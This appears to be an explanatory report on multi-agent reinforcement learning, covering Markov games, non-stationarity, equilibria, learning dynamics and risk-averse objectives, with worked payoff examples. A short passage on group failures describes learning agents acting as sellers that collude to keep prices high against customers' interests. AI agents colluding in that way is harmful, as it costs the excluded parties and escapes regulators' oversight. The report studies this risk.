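# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the risks of modelling other agents

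## How learning among other agents differs from learning alone

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes a situation, picks an action and gets a score for the result, such as a poker program, a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or the software that sets a shop's prices. The field combines reinforcement learning with game theory. Reinforcement learning developed around a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, and game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

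The designer of an agent that learns among others must decide how it should deal with them, and this choice affects what the agent could lose. The simplest design treats the other agents' behaviour as part of the environment. Other designs predict what the other agents will do, guard against wrong predictions, or act to change what the other agents learn.

### One agent in a fixed environment

A self-driving car on a slip road has to join a motorway. At each moment, its software observes a state (the positions and speeds of the vehicles, the wetness of the road), picks an action (pull out or wait) and receives a reward, a number that is high for a smooth merge and low for an emergency stop. The environment then moves to a new state. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) write this loop in the standard way, as a Markov decision process.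 It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing: in each state it gives every action a probability. The agent learns a policy that brings a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

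$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

Learning works in this setting because old experience stays valid. If pulling out into a gap of a certain size succeeded 87 times in 100 last month, it will succeed at about that rate next month. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state. After each step, it moves that estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. The estimates converge on the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, as Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues recount in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017). The proof assumes that the transition and reward functions do not change.

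### The Markov game and the moving target

Lloyd Shapley introduced the multi-agent version of the Markov decision process in 1953 as the stochastic game, now often called a Markov game. There are $N$ agents, each with its own actions and reward function. The only change from the single-agent model is that the next state and every agent's reward depend on the joint action, the list of all the agents' actions: $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N, s')$. The agents usually act simultaneously, so none can see what the others are choosing. The model reduces to a Markov decision process if there is only one agent, and to a repeated game if there is only one state. In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what happened before. For example, an agent following tit-for-tat, a famous rule for such games, cooperates first and then copies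 the other agent's last move.

Now look at this game from inside one agent. It picks its own action $a_i$, the others pick theirs (written $a_{-i}$), and a new state follows. The transition probabilities that agent $i$ in effect faces are an average over what the others might do, weighted by their policies. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) the formula reads, in slightly simpler notation:

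$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Suppose a car is trying to merge onto a motorway, and a car already there either makes room or holds its line. If the other car makes room, an attempt to merge succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and fails otherwise because of a wet surface or slow acceleration. If it holds its line, an attempt succeeds 15 per cent of the time. While the other car makes room 90 per cent of the time, the merging car's success rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 87 per cent. If the other car's software learns to make room only half the time, the rate falls to 55 per cent, even though the road, the weather, the physics and the merging car's policy have not changed.

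An agent learning among others faces non-stationarity, meaning that its surroundings change because other agents change their policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of the agent's return, which can change even when the environment and the agent's own policy stay fixed. The problem remains even if each agent's reward depends only on its own action, because the other agents' actions still affect which state comes next.

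Single-agent theory still applies when other agents are present, as long as their policies stay fixed. A fixed policy can be random, like that of a driver who always tosses a coin to decide whether to make room. Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives the exact condition in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*: an independent learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process when the other agents are stationary, and stops facing one precisely when they are learning.

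Treating the changes as extra noise and averaging them out tends to fail because, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, they come from the structured learning of other agents, which is nothing like white noise. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of two learners playing rock-paper-scissors. As one agent drifts towards paper, the other learns to favour scissors. Paper then loses more often, so the first agent changes its play, and the cycle can go on without end.

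Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the remedies by how much an agent assumes about the others. It can ignore them, forget old data quickly, prepare for an opponent of an assumed type, learn a model of each opponent, or reason about opponents who are modelling it in turn. Learning a model of another agent from its behaviour is called opponent modelling. The oldest version counts the opponent's past moves, so after three rocks and one scissors it puts the chance of another rock at 75 per cent. This estimate assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed. The faster the opponent learns, the less accurate the estimate becomes, and the moving-target problem returns.

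### Kinds of game, and three payoff tables

How much other agents matter to a learner depends on how their rewards relate to its own. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), classifies games by how the agents' reward functions are related. In a shared-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always sum to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. Games between these extremes are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. For example, two drivers on the same road may each want to be ahead, but neither wants a crash. The textbook calls these games general-sum, though strictly that term covers every game.

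Three small games recur throughout the field. In each table the row agent's payoff comes first.

**Matching pennies** (zero-sum)

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

**Prisoner's dilemma** (mixed-motive)

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Stag hunt** (mixed-motive, with a large common interest)

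| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5, 5 | −5, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, −5 | 2, 2 |

Reading them takes two definitions. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most it can get, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. If $J_i$ stands for agent $i$'s expected return, the policies $\pi^*$ are an equilibrium when

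$$J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \geq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomise, and some have several. Whether learning agents ever arrive at one is a separate matter.

In matching pennies, the row agent wins if the coins match and the column agent wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play each side half the time, which gives each an average of zero. An agent that plays heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 of the stake per round to an opponent that exploits the bias.

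In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to whatever the other agent does. It earns 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although it gives each agent 1 point and mutual cooperation would give each 3. When the game is repeated, defection may no longer be the best choice, because it can lead the other agent to stop cooperating in later rounds. Taking turns exploiting each other earns each agent 5 points over two rounds, compared with 6 for steady cooperation.

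The stag hunt has two equilibria in which nobody randomises: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag has an expected payoff of $5p - 5(1-p)$, or $10p - 5$, while hunting hare always yields 2. The two are equal at $p = 0.7$. An agent that is 65 per cent sure its partner will hunt stag therefore does better by hunting hare, although both would be better off if they both hunted stag. Predicting the other player can change an agent's best choice in the stag hunt but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so whether an accurate model of other agents is useful depends on the game.

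### What an average hides

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize average return, but very different gambles can have the same average. The first three rows below are lotteries with 100 equally likely tickets. The last row is the stag hunt at the point where hunting stag and hunting hare have the same average return.

| Gamble | Average | Variance | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
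| Every ticket pays 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 tickets pay 3, nine pay 0, one costs 70 | 2 | 53.1 | −14 |
| 90 tickets pay 1, nine pay 4, one pays 74 | 2 | 53.1 | 1 |
| Hunting stag with a partner who hunts 70% of the time | 2 | 21 | −5 |

Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from the mean. It separates the safe lottery from the others, but it gives the same score to a rare disaster and a rare windfall. The last column shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the lottery with the costly ticket, the worst five tickets are one loss of 70 and four blanks, which average −14. A CVaR means little without its percentage, because the figure for this lottery would be −70 over the worst 1 per cent and −7 over the worst 10 per cent.

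Both measures are common in work on a single agent. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) mapped 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, found no general definition of risk, and proposed several of their own. One of these, "domain risk", arises when the same action in the same state can lead to better or worse results by chance, as when a robot slips. An agent that counts its neighbours as part of the environment would class a neighbour's change in behaviour as domain risk, along with a wet road. An agent among other agents benefits from distinguishing the two.

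Go back to the slip road, and let a completed merge be worth 5 and a failed one −5. While the other car makes room 90 per cent of the time, pulling out has an average of 3.7 and a variance of 11.31. A standard identity splits that variance in two:

$$\text{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(G \mid a_{-i})] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[G \mid a_{-i}])$$

The first term, **environment risk**, measures the uncertainty that remains once the other car's action is known, which comes from the wet surface and the slow acceleration. Here it is 5.55. The second term, **strategic risk**, measures how much the expected result varies with the other car's choice, and it is 5.76. Better tyres would reduce the environment risk. Reducing the strategic risk requires a better forecast of the other driver, a signal between the cars, or a choice whose result depends less on what the other driver does, such as waiting.

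When the other car makes room only half the time, the average drops from 3.7 to 0.5 and the strategic part of the variance rises to 16. The environment part also rises, to 8.75, although the road is the same, because the car now pulls out more often into tight gaps, where the outcome depends more on luck. The two kinds of risk are defined separately, but the other car's behaviour affects both.

The other car may have stopped making room because the merging car brakes and waits whenever it meets resistance, and the cars around it have learned that resisting works. If so, the merging car's own caution caused the change. This is **agent-induced feedback**, in which an agent's behaviour changes what others learn, or what the environment offers, and that change affects the agent's own returns. Strategic risk is present even against an opponent with a fixed policy, but agent-induced feedback requires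 other agents that adapt or an environment that responds. It is also harder to measure, because a log of a thousand merges from the period when other cars still made room gives an accurate variance for that period but no sign of the later loss.

### How agents train together

An agent's exposure to all this depends partly on whom it met in training. Four set-ups account for most of the work.

- **Independent learning** gives each agent an ordinary single-agent method and lets it treat the others as part of the environment. Non-stationarity is at its worst here and the usual guarantees lapse, though performance need not: Maisonhaute and colleagues note good results for independent learners in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of cooperative battle tasks from a video game.
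- **Centralised training with decentralised execution** lets the learning process see more than the agents will see later, often through a shared "critic" that scores actions with everyone's observations in view. Once training ends, each agent acts on its own observations alone.
- **Self-play** trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. Some authors use the word more loosely, for any training in which all the agents run the same learning algorithm.
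- **Training against a population** replaces the single opponent with a pool of different policies, which may include past versions and specialists trained to find weaknesses. DeepMind's StarCraft II player AlphaStar is a well-known case.

Self-play removes the need to design an opponent, but it gives an agent no experience of others who play differently. Training against a population of agents broadens that experience only to the extent that those agents vary in how they play.

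### Three ways for a group to fail

Risk in the sense above concerns a single agent's return. Agents can also fail as a group, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three forms of such failure by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

**Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side, but deadly if some drivers use the other. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar conflict with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The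 experiment shows that two agents can each follow a workable rule and still fail together, but not how often this happens on real roads, because the experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules.

**Conflict** is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome of a mixed-motive game in which someone could do better without anyone doing worse. Examples include war, overfishing and the textbook case, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters who both hunt hare instead of stag are a borderline case. Their payoffs differ when one hunts stag alone, which makes the game mixed-motive, but they avoid the stag because each doubts the other, not because their interests really clash. Hammond and colleagues allow for such cases by extending miscoordination to games with a large common interest.

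**Collusion** is cooperation against the interest of others. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma are sellers, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Customers, who do not appear in the table, now pay for the sellers' 3 each, and a regulator would want to prevent the same outcome that previously counted as success. A method that makes agents better at reaching mutual cooperation also makes them better at colluding.

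Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where more capable agents may cause worse outcomes.

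## What theory proves about agents that learn from one another

A Q-learner that learns alone is guaranteed to find the best policy. That guarantee no longer holds when other agents learn too, but theory still proves some things about what they learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that if independent learners converge on policies without randomness, those policies form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise some agent would have a better reply and would still be moving towards it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, prove a result in the other direction for Q-learners that explore at a fixed rate. If each agent's preferred action under a set of policies is strictly the best one in every situation, given how the others behave, learners that start near those policies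 settle on them.

Theory can therefore still identify the points to which learning could converge. Whether it converges, and to which point, depends on the game and the learning rule.

### From Shapley to minimax Q-learning

In 1953, Shapley gave the first proof that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have stationary equilibrium policies, meaning policies that depend only on the current state. Fink later extended the proof to general-sum games with more players, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. Lin and colleagues add that no agent can do better by switching alone to another policy, even one that uses the whole history of play. But a proof that equilibrium policies exist doesn't give an agent a method for finding them.

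Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a learning method for the two-player zero-sum case. Minimax Q-learning stores a value $Q(s, a, o)$ for each pairing of the agent's own action $a$ with an opponent's action $o$, and after each step it updates

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. An ordinary Q-learner sets $V$ to the value of its best action. Littman's method sets it to the most that the agent can guarantee itself:

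$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o)$$

In matching pennies, always playing heads guarantees only −1 and an even mix guarantees 0, so the agent learns to randomise evenly without having to predict its opponent. The worst case stays the same however the opponent's policy changes, so the agent no longer faces a moving target, provided that the opponent tries each action often enough for the agent to fill in its table.

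The same caution lowers an agent's payoff in other games. In the stag hunt, a policy that hunts stag with probability $p$ guarantees only $2 - 7p$, so a minimax agent always hunts hare, even with a partner that has hunted stag in every round. Planning for the worst case makes sense if the other agent gains from causing it, but a stag hunter gains nothing from its partner's loss.

One could instead set $V$ to the value of a Nash equilibrium in each state. But the stag hunt has one equilibrium worth 5 to each agent and another worth 2. Two agents that assume different equilibria will misjudge every state that leads to the hunt.

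### Why simultaneous learners circle

Many learning methods never solve a table of values. They nudge the agent's policy in whichever direction currently raises its return. In matching pennies, let $x$ be twice the row agent's probability of heads, minus 1, and define $y$ in the same way for the column agent. The row agent's average payoff is then $xy$, the column agent's is $-xy$, and the equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. If both agents take simultaneous steps of size 0.1,

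$$x' = x + 0.1y, \qquad y' = y - 0.1x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so after 100 steps the agents are about 1.64 times as far away as they were at the start. If the row agent begins by playing heads 60 per cent of the time and the column agent 50 per cent, then after 100 steps they have circled the equilibrium about one and a half times and play heads 36 and 58 per cent of the time, respectively. At every step, each agent moves in the right direction given what the other is doing at that moment.

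Three corrections help, and the same example shows by how much.

| Method | Distance after 100 steps (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Plain simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Average of the plain policies | 0.26 |
| Optimism | 0.61 |
| Regularisation | 0.61 |

Averaging works because the policies on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. Over the 100 steps, the row agent's average is 49 per cent heads and the column agent's is 48. With a fixed step size, the growing spiral eventually spoils the average too, so proofs typically use steps that shrink. Optimism replaces the latest gradient with twice the latest gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to predicting that the opponent will keep moving the same way. It is related to, but milder than, methods in which learners anticipate each other's updates.

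Regularisation gives the agent a small penalty for deviating from an even mix of actions. In the table, the penalty's pull back towards that mix is a tenth of the agent's deviation. In matching pennies, the even mix is the equilibrium, so the penalty pulls the agent towards it. In a game with an uneven equilibrium, the penalty shifts the point where the agents settle, so the designer has to reduce the penalty over time to get close to the true equilibrium.

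The average policy is a poor guide to risk because no agent plays it. At step 100, the row agent plays heads 36 per cent of the time, so a new opponent can win 0.28 per round from it, compared with 0.02 from the average policy. Researchers have therefore looked for proofs of last-iterate convergence, in which the policies that agents actually play approach equilibrium. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a general way to convert convergence of the average policies into last-iterate convergence. It applies when each agent's payoff is linear in its own strategy and in the joint strategy of its opponents, as in any two-player matrix game. Linearity lets an agent play its running average and still work out, by subtraction, what it would have earned against its opponents' latest unaveraged strategies.

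Two papers from 2026 extend last-iterate results to games with changing states. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* covers networks of agents whose payoffs split into separate games with each neighbour. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* covers agents that see only the reward for the action they took, which is closer to the information a deployed agent would have. Both papers are limited to zero-sum games. The conversion of Cai and colleagues also applies to other games, but it gives the last iterates only the convergence that the averages already had, and in general-sum games the averages need not approach a Nash equilibrium.

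### Why general games are harder

Outside special classes such as zero-sum games, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, even for two players and a single table of payoffs. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) call this PPAD-hardness in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*. An equilibrium always exists, but no known method finds one quickly in every game as the number of actions grows. The two-by-two tables in this report can be solved by hand in a minute, and many larger games are easy too. But the result rules out hopes for a universal learning rule, because if some rule quickly led agents to a Nash equilibrium in every game, anyone could compute equilibria quickly by simulating the agents.

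No-regret learning has a more modest aim. An agent's regret is the extra amount it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, against the moves that the others actually made:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)$$

Here $u_i$ is the agent's payoff in one round. A no-regret rule drives the average regret per round towards zero (or below it), whatever the other agents do. If all the agents follow such rules, the distribution of their joint actions over the rounds played so far approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions over joint actions in which no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The proof is short because regret and coarse correlated equilibrium are both defined by comparing actual play with the best fixed action.

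This result holds for any number of agents and any payoffs, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can include foolish play. Take this game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, −1 |
| **C** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Action C is strictly dominated because A's payoff is exactly 1 higher whatever the other agent does. Suppose a shared signal sends both agents to A, both to B or both to C, each a third of the time. Each agent then averages 2.33. An agent that committed to A would average 1.67, and one that committed to B or C would average less, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though the agents play C a third of the time. An agent that saw the signal for C would do better to play A, but the definition doesn't cover deviations made after seeing the signal.

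Some no-regret rules would avoid C. For example, a rule that favours actions with higher total past payoffs would drop C, because A earns more in every round. But someone who knows only that an opponent has no regret can't exclude C, and Mazumdar and colleagues note that the set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large.

Markov games add another obstacle. Agents can work backwards from a known last step, solving one payoff table at a time, but in a game without one, the value of each state depends on play in other states, whose values may depend on the first. Mazumdar and colleagues report that stationary coarse correlated equilibria are also PPAD-hard to compute in general-sum Markov games. They also prove that certain equilibria among risk-averse agents that optimise imperfectly are easier to compute.

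### How noise selects an equilibrium in the stag hunt

Even when agents reach an equilibrium, it may be the worse one. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts stag with a probability above 0.7. In a simple model from Peysakhovich and Lerer, each agent estimates that probability, plays its best response, and adjusts its estimate after seeing what the partner did. The pair ends up hunting stag if both estimates start above the threshold, and hare if both start below it. With starting estimates drawn evenly between 0 and 1, 9 per cent of pairs are sure to end up hunting stag and 49 per cent are sure to end up hunting hare. For the other 42 per cent, the result depends on how fast each agent adjusts its estimate.

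Exploration can then make a pair that has settled on one choice switch to the other. Suppose that each agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time, so that an agent that prefers stag hunts it 95 per cent of the time, and that each judges its partner by the last ten rounds. If the partner hunted hare in four of those rounds, stag looks like the worse choice. This happens by chance in about one ten-round window in 1,000. Switching from hare to stag requires the partner to have hunted stag by accident in eight of the ten rounds, which has a chance of about one in 600 million.

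Game theorists call hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium in this game, because it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that when mistakes are rare, only the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-player coordination game persists in the long run. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* recounts their result and shows that it depends on agents being unable to choose their partners. When agents can return to partners with whom they did well, stag hunters end up visiting other stag hunters, and the population can settle on either equilibrium.

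The learning rule also affects which outcome agents settle on. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) tested two rules in a two-stage stag hunt, where both agents must choose stag twice to earn 3.75 each, and earn 1 each if they hunt hare together. Under the first rule, log-linear learning, agents usually pick the action with the highest payoff against the other's current choice, with mistakes that grow rarer over time. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, play concentrated on hare. The second rule labels each agent content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action apart from rare experiments, a discontent one acts at random, and a high payoff makes an agent more likely to become content. With this rule, agents still made mistakes, but play concentrated on stag because the best joint outcome was now the hardest to leave.

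A designer who controls only one agent can change what that agent values. Peysakhovich and Lerer give it a weight $w$ on its partner's reward and $1 - w$ on its own, and prove that this enlarges the range of starting estimates that lead to stag. With the payoffs used here, the agent's threshold falls from 0.7 to $0.7(1-w)$, or 0.35 if it weighs both rewards equally. However, the agent takes on more strategic risk. With equal weights, it will hunt stag even if its partner does so only 40 per cent of the time, and will receive an average of −1 instead of the safe 2. By contrast, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found that the more risk-averse learners in a simulated stag hunt settled on hare.

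### When luck in learning favours cooperation

Noise comes from sampling as well as exploration. An agent estimates the value of an action from a limited batch of experiences, so the estimate varies by chance. Geng and colleagues show that these fluctuations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, where $B$ is the number of experiences in a batch. In their simulated stag hunt, agents that started by hunting hare switched to stag sooner when the batches were small.

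They also derive how often agents switch. Let $R$ be the payoff when both hunt stag, $S$ the payoff for hunting stag alone, $T$ the payoff for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and $P$ the payoff when both hunt hare. With rare exploration and large enough batches, the switching rates behave like

$$\text{stag to hare: } e^{-\frac{B(R-T)^2}{\alpha(T-P)^2}} \qquad \text{hare to stag: } e^{-\frac{B(P-S)^2}{\alpha(R-S)^2}}$$

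Geng and colleagues conclude that agents spend more time on stag if stag is risk-dominant. Under their formulas, this can also happen when hare is risk-dominant. For example, if we change the earlier stag hunt so that a hare hunter receives 3 when its partner goes after stag, hare is still risk-dominant and the threshold for stag rises to 0.78. But the exponents are $-4B/\alpha$ for leaving stag and $-0.49B/\alpha$ for leaving hare, so agents leave hare far more often and spend more time on stag.

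The apparent conflict with Kandori, Mailath and Rob arises because the two models treat noise differently. An agent that has settled on hare rarely tries stag, so it estimates the value of stag from a few widely varying results, and a lucky batch can make stag look good. The analysis also assumes self-play with a single set of estimates, so both sides switch together and nobody hunts stag alone. Two separate learners would need to be lucky at about the same time.

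Sampling noise can also help agents that learn separately to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two agents that remember only the previous round. In the limit of rare exploration, three pairs of strategies are stable: both agents always defect, both play grim trigger, or both play win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation, so one exploratory defection can end cooperation for a long time. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after any round in which the two agents made the same choice, so after a stray defection the pair defects together once and then returns to cooperating.

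The stability of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs. Barfuss and Meylahn set mutual cooperation at 1, mutual defection at 0 and defecting against a cooperator at 1.5. A one-off defection then earns 1.5 followed by 0, compared with 1 and 1 for cooperating, so cooperation is better if the discount factor is above 0.5. Exploration raises that threshold to about 0.6 if agents act at random 10 per cent of the time, and to 0.93 at 30 per cent. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier in this report, a defection earns 5 and then 1, while cooperation earns 3 and 3. The totals are equal, so any discounting makes defection better, and win-stay, lose-shift cannot sustain cooperation.

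Barfuss and Meylahn then removed the sampling noise by letting agents learn from exact averages. At best, 40 to 50 per cent of random starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift. When agents learned from noisy batches of a few thousand steps instead, the share rose above 80 per cent. The number of pairs stuck in mutual defection or grim trigger first rose and then fell, which suggests that noise dislodges agents from those strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift, though Barfuss and Meylahn offer this as a hypothesis. Geng and colleagues have since developed a theory of the noise, but their formulas for switching rates cover only the stag hunt.

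The effect requires agents that care about future rewards and explore a little. Exploring 30 per cent of the time led to little cooperation, and exploring 3 per cent of the time slowed learning. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) makes a more favourable case for exploration in games where the agents' actions change the state of the environment.

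Cooperation among learners can also be a mistake. Geng and colleagues examined a single-round dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Q-learners with optimistic starting estimates can keep cooperating as long as they explore less than about 29 per cent of the time, although defecting would always give them a higher payoff. They explore too little to correct their estimates, and cooperation disappears when they explore more.

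### What the proofs assume

Some of these results give a single agent a guarantee that holds whatever the others do. A minimax policy keeps its guaranteed value against any opponent, and a no-regret rule keeps its average regret low against any sequence of moves. The results on cycling, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma predict what a whole group will do, but they assume that every agent's learning rule is known and usually that all agents share it. Relying on such a prediction is a source of strategic risk, because the designer may be wrong about how the other agents learn.

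The predictions are also sensitive to details. Barfuss and Meylahn leave open whether their result holds for agents that explore by choosing better actions more often instead of picking at random. Zhang and colleagues prove where play ends up but not how long it takes to get there, and their method requires each agent to observe the others' actions. Learning can be slow even in tiny games. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents had only two actions and four possible memories of the last round, yet they needed about a million steps to learn to cooperate when they updated after every step instead of in batches.

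## Mathematical models of aversion to risk from other agents

An agent that maximises its average return will rely on a partner whenever doing so raises that average, however bad the result if the partner fails. A designer who wants more caution can add **strategic risk aversion** to the objective, so that the agent gives up some average return to be less exposed to what other agents do. This requires a measure of exposure.

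### Subtracting the variance

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, start with an example of two cars on a two-way road, each stuck behind a slow tractor. A car that overtakes alone arrives early, but if both overtake, they block the middle of the road.

| Who overtakes | First car's payoff | Second car's payoff |
|---|---|---|
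| Neither car | 5 | 5 |
| Only the first car | 20 | 0 |
| Only the second car | 0 | 20 |
| Both cars | −50 | −50 |

Overtaking is the best response to a driver who stays in lane. Slumbers and colleagues then assume that each driver does the opposite of what it intends 1 per cent of the time. Against a driver who intends to stay, overtaking earns about 20 on average with a variance of 47.6, and staying earns about 5 with a variance of 0.32. They score a policy by

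$$\mathbb{E}[u] - \gamma\,\text{Var}(u)$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on risk. Staying scores higher than overtaking once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.32, or 0.30 if the averages are not rounded.

The variance in this formula is strategic risk, as defined earlier. Slumbers and colleagues average the agent's payoff over its own random choices, then measure how much that average changes with the other driver's action. An agent can therefore lower its measured risk by randomising between actions. At $\gamma = 0.32$, the best reply to the 1 per cent driver is to overtake 46 per cent of the time, which scores 7.7, compared with 5.0 for always staying and 3.9 for always overtaking. Always staying becomes the best reply only when $\gamma$ reaches about 2.

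If both drivers have a $\gamma$ of 0.32, the game has an equilibrium in which each overtakes about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent in the corresponding equilibrium of the ordinary game. The chance that both overtake at once falls from 5.3 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

Slumbers and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. They also prove that, for any average payoff an agent wants, some value of $\gamma$ achieves it with the least possible variance, though a designer may not know in advance which value that is. Another drawback, which they acknowledge, is that variance counts good surprises as risk. Suppose one action always yields 1, while another yields 1 when the partner does the usual thing and 11 the one time in ten that it doesn't. The second action never yields less than the first, but its variance is 9. At $\gamma = 0.32$ it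 scores −0.88 and the first action scores 1, so the agent chooses the first.

### An adversary that stays close to the partner

Mazumdar and colleagues avoid that problem by using convex risk measures, a family from mathematical finance in which an action that never pays less never counts as riskier. Their agent evaluates a policy as if an adversary chose the partner's behaviour in order to hurt it. The adversary pays a penalty for departing from the partner's actual policy, so it can't simply assume the worst. With the most common penalty, the value of a policy is

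$$\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[u] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{-i})\right\} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{-i}}\!\left[e^{-\tau u}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the partner's actual policy, $p$ is the adversary's version of it, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \sum p\log(p/\pi)$, measures how far apart they are. The right-hand side is called the entropic risk measure. It approaches the ordinary average as $\tau$ goes to zero, and the worst case that Littman's minimax agent plans for as $\tau$ goes to infinity.

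In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns 3 on average with a partner that hunts stag 80 per cent of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, the adversary lowers the partner's reliability to 60 per cent, which cuts the average to about 0.95, and the penalty adds back about 1.1. The resulting value of 2.05 is only just above the 2 that hunting hare guarantees. For small $\tau$, the entropic measure is close to the average minus $\tau/2$ times the variance, so it resembles the rule for the two cars when the stakes are low.

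The size of $\tau$ can only be interpreted relative to the payoffs. An agent with $\tau = 0.1$ in a game whose payoffs differ by 10 is exactly as cautious as one with $\tau = 1$ in the same game with every payoff divided by 10.

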